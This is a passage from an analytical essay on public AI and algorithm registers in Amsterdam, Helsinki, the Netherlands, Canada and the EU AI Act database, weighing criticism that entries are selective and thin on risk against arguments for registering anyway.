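The database shares some aims with the white paper. Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, most of the information must be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. The Commission could have learned from the registers, because it helped organise the summit where the cities launched them, the year before it proposed the Act. But EU product safety law was another possible model, since it already provided for a database of medical devices. Article 71 does not mention any earlier register, though laws rarely name their models. Proof of influence would have to come from the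 Commission's 2021 impact assessment or the drafting record. Unless those documents cite the cities, the only evidence is the shared aims and the Commission's role in the summit.

The Dutch government treated its own register as an addition to EU law. In a letter in the records of the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2022), it said the register went "a step further" than the European rules.

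Residents of Helsinki and Amsterdam cannot use the EU database yet. The Commission will not set it up until the second half of 2027, according to Henning's *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (2026). The legal timetable is confusing because the EU changed only part of it. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), one reason was that the technical standards for these systems were not ready.

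Under the amended dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as policing and employment now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The postponement does not mention the section that contains Article 49. On a literal reading, the duty to register has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, more than a year before the database is likely to open. A provider could argue that it has nothing to register yet, because the rules defining a high-risk system are among those postponed.

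Public bodies may have even longer to comply. The law firm Cooley gives 2 August 2030 as the compliance date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. If that date also covers registration, city and national registers could remain the main public source of information on these systems for several years.

A provider may decide that its system is exempt from the high-risk rules, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission proposed that such providers no longer have to register in the database, but Parliament and the member states refused. The 2026 changes still require a simplified entry for these systems, so outsiders will be able to see which ones companies have declared exempt.

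The public will not be able to see the entries for some of the most sensitive systems. Organisations must register many uses of AI in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section of the database, which requires fewer details and is open only to the Commission and certain national authorities. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the database also direct providers of systems for water, gas, heating and electricity supply to national databases. A resident who wants to know whether the police use a particular system may therefore learn more from a city register, if the city has chosen to list it.

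### Why coming first does not prove influence

The Global Partnership on AI counted 69 algorithm repositories in 2024, so public lists of algorithms had spread well beyond Helsinki and Amsterdam. The count doesn't measure how many of the others followed those two cities. New York's effort began before either register, and Antibes worked from a French template. Scandals such as the Dutch benefits affair gave governments a separate reason to publish.

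## Were the registers selective and thin on risk?

Academics started to argue about the two registers within a month of the launch. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service* (2020), liked how ordinary the first eight entries were, with subjects such as parking and maintenance reports. He thought they would teach residents to see AI as something like a utility, which a city could govern with the kind of rules it already has for running other services responsibly. He also thought other cities could copy the format and compare notes on which systems work.

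Floridi also thought that a register would improve officials' decisions about what to build even if nobody read it, because officials would know that "someone may be watching." He thought trust would take more than openness, and he wanted residents' feedback to have real consequences and residents to help design systems before a city deployed them. He acknowledged that eight services were not many, but the cities planned to add the rest.

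### Cath and Jansen's reply

Cath and Jansen answered Floridi in 2021, drawing on their fieldwork in the Netherlands. By then the cities still had eight entries between them, all volunteered by departments. None covered welfare or policing, where researchers have most often found algorithmic discrimination. This undercuts Floridi's main point, because a mild list that departments chose themselves shows what they were comfortable publishing and is little evidence of how ordinary the city's AI is.

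Cath and Jansen doubted that the cities would later add sensitive systems to their registers. The Dutch government had revealed little about how SyRI, its welfare fraud system, worked, so they thought it unlikely that Amsterdam's register would ever have listed such a system. Even if it had, residents of the other cities that tried SyRI would have learned nothing about its use there.

They also objected that the register covered only the municipality's own systems. It described Amsterdam's parking scan cars but not the scanning vehicles that companies operated in the city. It described the city's experiment in monitoring crowds with cameras but had no entry for the police, who were testing facial recognition in the same places. A resident who read the register could conclude that it covered everything.

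Between January and August 2021, Amsterdam took two entries off its list. One described a system for checking whether people kept 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic. The description was still on the website, but the homepage no longer linked to it, and Cath and Jansen could not tell why.

Finally, Cath and Jansen objected that a city that registers a system after deciding to use it invites comments on the details, when the real question may be whether it needs the system at all. They believe that AI is rarely the right way to deliver public services. This claim is much broader than their criticism of the registers, and even a complete register would not settle it.

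They called the danger "ethics theater", by analogy with security theater, meaning visible precautions that make people feel safe without protecting them much. They aimed the phrase partly at academics. In their view, writers who praise a register's potential and ignore what it lacks help create a false impression that someone is holding the city to account. Peljto and colleagues later applied the phrase to the registers themselves.

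Cath and Jansen conceded that the registers were a laudable first step, hoped the experiment would succeed and thought it was too early to assess its benefits. They also reported that Amsterdam's staff spoke honestly about the limitations.

### Which systems are missing?

Some sensitive systems have appeared since then. Rotterdam has registered Avola, which caseworkers use to help decide whether someone is eligible for welfare. *The map is not the territory* (2025), an anonymised workshop paper, explains that Avola applies the written law as coded rules, which legal experts have checked. A welfare system that applies eligibility rules is less contentious, though, than one that looks for fraud.

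Cath and Jansen expected Amsterdam to leave systems like Smart Check, the city's pilot for detecting welfare fraud, out of its register. An entry for Smart Check would show that the city was willing to list such a system, but it is unconfirmed whether Amsterdam published one.

The Dutch national register is broader than the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers. Open State's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024), a report by a Dutch transparency group, counted 610 entries on 2 December 2024. Public bodies had labelled 286 of them as impactful and 25 as high-risk AI systems, together about half the total. But only 114 of 342 municipalities had published an entry, so listing algorithms had evidently not become normal practice for Dutch local government four years after the two cities opened their registers.

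Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, studied how Dutch organisations choose what to publish. She analysed 33 policy documents and interviewed 27 people from public bodies that run registers and from the oversight authorities and watchdog groups that might use them. By the time of an interim presentation, Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet's *AI Registers for Public Organizations* (2023), she had analysed five registers and interviewed six responsible managers, seven people from oversight authorities and seven from watchdog groups.

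Nieuwenhuizen concluded that public organisations disclose selectively, which supports the core of Cath and Jansen's criticism. Peljto and colleagues also cite her finding that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, which is consistent with Open State's count.

The share of all systems missing from the register is much harder to estimate, because nobody has a full list. Open State estimated that the register held under 2% of impactful algorithms. It multiplied 1,600 government organisations by ten systems each, a rough average from the developers of a Dutch human rights assessment, and compared the resulting 16,000 systems with the 286 in the register. The same developers suggested about five systems for a small municipality and 20 for a large one, so the total depends heavily on how many of the 1,600 organisations are small. Open State was also promoting its own transparency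 model at the time. Even if the true total were only 4,000, though, the register would have held about 7% of them. Open State also cites the Netherlands Court of Audit, which put the share of algorithms in the register at 5%.

National ministries did particularly badly. In December 2023 they promised a complete register by 2025, but a year later the 15 ministries had published 22 entries between them, and five had published none.

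One gap in the register concerns childcare benefit, the payment at the centre of the 2021 scandal. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), a news agency story based on reporting by de Volkskrant, says the benefits agency still uses an unregistered algorithm to find parents who may have to repay large sums. The agency has used it since 2022 and offers these parents a personal adviser to help prevent debt, which more than 1,800 had accepted by June 2024. In May 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit warned that the agency could use what parents told their advisers to detect fraud, because staff who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes. Residents could not have found this risk in the register.

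Some systems are missing for reasons other than secrecy. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, notes that smaller organisations tend to lag on transparency because they have little capacity to spare for managing the technology they use. This could explain many of the absent municipalities, but hardly the ministries.

Other organisations may not know they have algorithms to register. In October 2026, Gemeente.nu reported on an audit of ten national bodies by the Auditdienst Rijk, the central government's internal auditor. Five had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and two described bought algorithms as a blind spot. It was not always clear whether the developer or the user should register a product. Municipalities buy much of their software, so they probably have the same problem.

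Cath and Jansen's other complaints have been only partly resolved. They objected that a city list leaves out other authorities, which the national register partly addresses by now including more than 500 public bodies. A company that scans licence plates for its own purposes still has no reason to appear in it. Amsterdam has kept its retired holiday-rental algorithm on its register, while Helsinki has removed two of its original chatbots.

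Amsterdam listed its holiday-rental algorithm well before the official start of use, though after approving a trial, which makes it a partial counterexample on timing. The Dutch standard still allows but does not require organisations to register a system before deployment. Peljto and colleagues describe a disagreement about early registration. Several research and advocacy groups want it so that residents can take part in the decision. Lorenz, who drew up a 2025 proposal for a German register, would exclude planned systems because she wants the public to see what governments actually use.

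### What do the entries say about risk?

An entry can be thin on risk because the template has no question about it, or because an official leaves the answer blank. The second explanation fits the Dutch case better. The 2020 white paper listed risk among its eight subjects, the Eurocities schema has fields for it, and the Dutch publication standard includes questions about both risk management and impact assessments. Amsterdam's holiday-rental entry follows that standard but contains almost nothing about discrimination.

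Open State found that 127 of the 610 entries reported a data protection impact assessment and 15 reported the Dutch human rights assessment. The register did not include the assessments, so readers could see that an organisation had looked for risks but not what it had found. According to Peljto and colleagues, Nieuwenhuizen found a fundamental rights assessment in 5% of entries. The figures may differ because the two studies counted at different times or included different kinds of assessment.

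These percentages need some care because the human rights assessment was fairly new and voluntary, and some tools, such as one that predicts when a waste container will be full, hardly need one. But even if all the reported assessments belonged to the 311 systems labelled impactful or high-risk, only about four in ten of those systems would have had a privacy assessment and fewer than one in twenty a human rights assessment.

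The Auditdienst Rijk looked more closely at a smaller group of 37 entries from the ten national bodies. Digital Government announced the results on 23 October 2026. The auditors tested the quality of published entries, so their findings don't show how many systems were missing. According to Gemeente.nu, the administrative fields were almost always in order, but most of the substantive fields did not follow the publication standard. The impact assessment field was empty in two thirds of the entries, and an outsider could not understand a third of the entries.

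A second audit, of eight national bodies, may explain some of the register's empty fields. The auditors were testing the government's guidance on responsible algorithm use, which six of the eight had barely known about beforehand. Only three could largely demonstrate that their algorithm complied with data protection law, and only two of the algorithms had measurable indicators connected to their purpose. If organisations in the register are in a similar position, some of the empty fields are accurate, because there is no assessment to report. Adding more fields would not help much until the organisations had carried out those assessments.

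### The same gaps in Canada

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. The government designed it for the whole federal administration, so it helps show whether these faults are limited to city projects. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all 409 systems in the register.

The register covers 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies, though some of the others may have no AI to report. Chinook, a widely criticised tool that immigration staff use in processing visa and permit applications, is a clearer gap. The register has no entry under that name, although Das and colleagues acknowledge that officials may have described it under another one.

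The register does include other sensitive systems. The border agency lists a tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods using 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. But the entry barely explains how officers review or interpret the flags. Many entries in the register mention no risks or limitations, and few systems have a completed impact assessment.

The cause is partly different from the Dutch one, because the Canadian government didn't ask about risk, while Dutch organisations are asked but often don't answer. The fields that Das and colleagues describe include users, capabilities, data sources, results and suppliers, but none is specifically for risk. Other Canadian rules do require impact assessments for automated decision systems, but these aren't consistently published either. Das and colleagues cite an earlier count in which only 4% of 303 automated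 government tools had a public assessment.

### Who are the entries for?

In 2024, the Rotterdam Court of Auditors concluded that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform, according to *The map is not the territory*. Auditors and researchers had found the entries too technical for residents and not technical enough for experts. Longer descriptions could give experts enough detail but easily make the entries even harder for residents to understand.

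Watchdog groups and oversight authorities, the people best placed to use a register, also told Nieuwenhuizen that they did not currently find the registers useful. One interviewee recalled that the original goal had been to let citizens check for unlawful discrimination, but that it had since become a general wish for more transparency. That goal was too vague for the interviewee to say which information an entry needed. A policy officer admitted that the organisation was still working out how to hold the public debate its guidelines called for.

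Peljto and colleagues report that Nieuwenhuizen would write primarily for intermediaries, such as journalists and regulators, if the purpose is outside accountability. This fits Cath and Jansen's observation that a small and overworked group of experts, campaigners and reporters does most of the checking. *The map is not the territory* proposes making the register a guide to fuller documents held elsewhere in the organisation. Residents could then read a short entry and experts could consult the fuller documents, but the Dutch audits give reason to doubt that those documents exist.

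### The case for registering anyway

Nieuwenhuizen called registers "a meaningful box-ticking exercise", poor tools for public transparency but potentially useful to the officials who complete them. To write an entry, they have to ask whether the system is justified, what its legal basis is and how the organisation manages its risks. Several of her interviewees spoke of greater awareness and better decisions.

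Kari Spijker works on algorithm governance at the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM). In Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026), Spijker said that registering had forced staff to decide what they counted as an algorithm and had prompted the regulator to update and expand its internal list. The ACM had 15 entries in the national register by February 2026 and expected to add many more.

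This partly supports Floridi's idea that a register can improve conduct even if few people read it, but the evidence is modest. Nieuwenhuizen described the disciplining effect as potential, and she relied on what people told her rather than comparing decisions before and after registration. The ACM's account comes from a government website that promotes the register. One of Nieuwenhuizen's interviewees warned that organisations often want a register without paying for its upkeep, which makes it "a kind of token gesture".

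The benefit may not require publication. Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet described a process in which organisations take stock of their algorithms, classify the risks and register them internally before publishing anything. Much of the useful thinking could happen in those early stages. The prospect of outside readers may make officials take it more seriously, as Floridi expected, but nobody seems to have separated that effect from the effect of the internal work.

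Officials also have a reasonable argument for withholding some information. Martijn Ridderbos, a board member at the ACM, said that full disclosure of certain algorithms could undermine the regulator's supervision. A company that knew exactly which signals the ACM looked for could avoid producing them. The ACM therefore describes the technique in general terms and leaves out sources and specific methods. This is better than omitting the system, because people at least learn that it exists.

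But the same argument applies to nearly every fraud or policing system, and those are the systems Cath and Jansen most wanted to see. Ridderbos said the ACM does not withhold what the public should know "based on our criteria", but readers cannot check how the ACM applies those criteria. The secure section of the EU's planned database will at least let outside authorities read the entries on police and border systems. A city could similarly publish a short description of each fraud system and give the full entry to an outside auditor.
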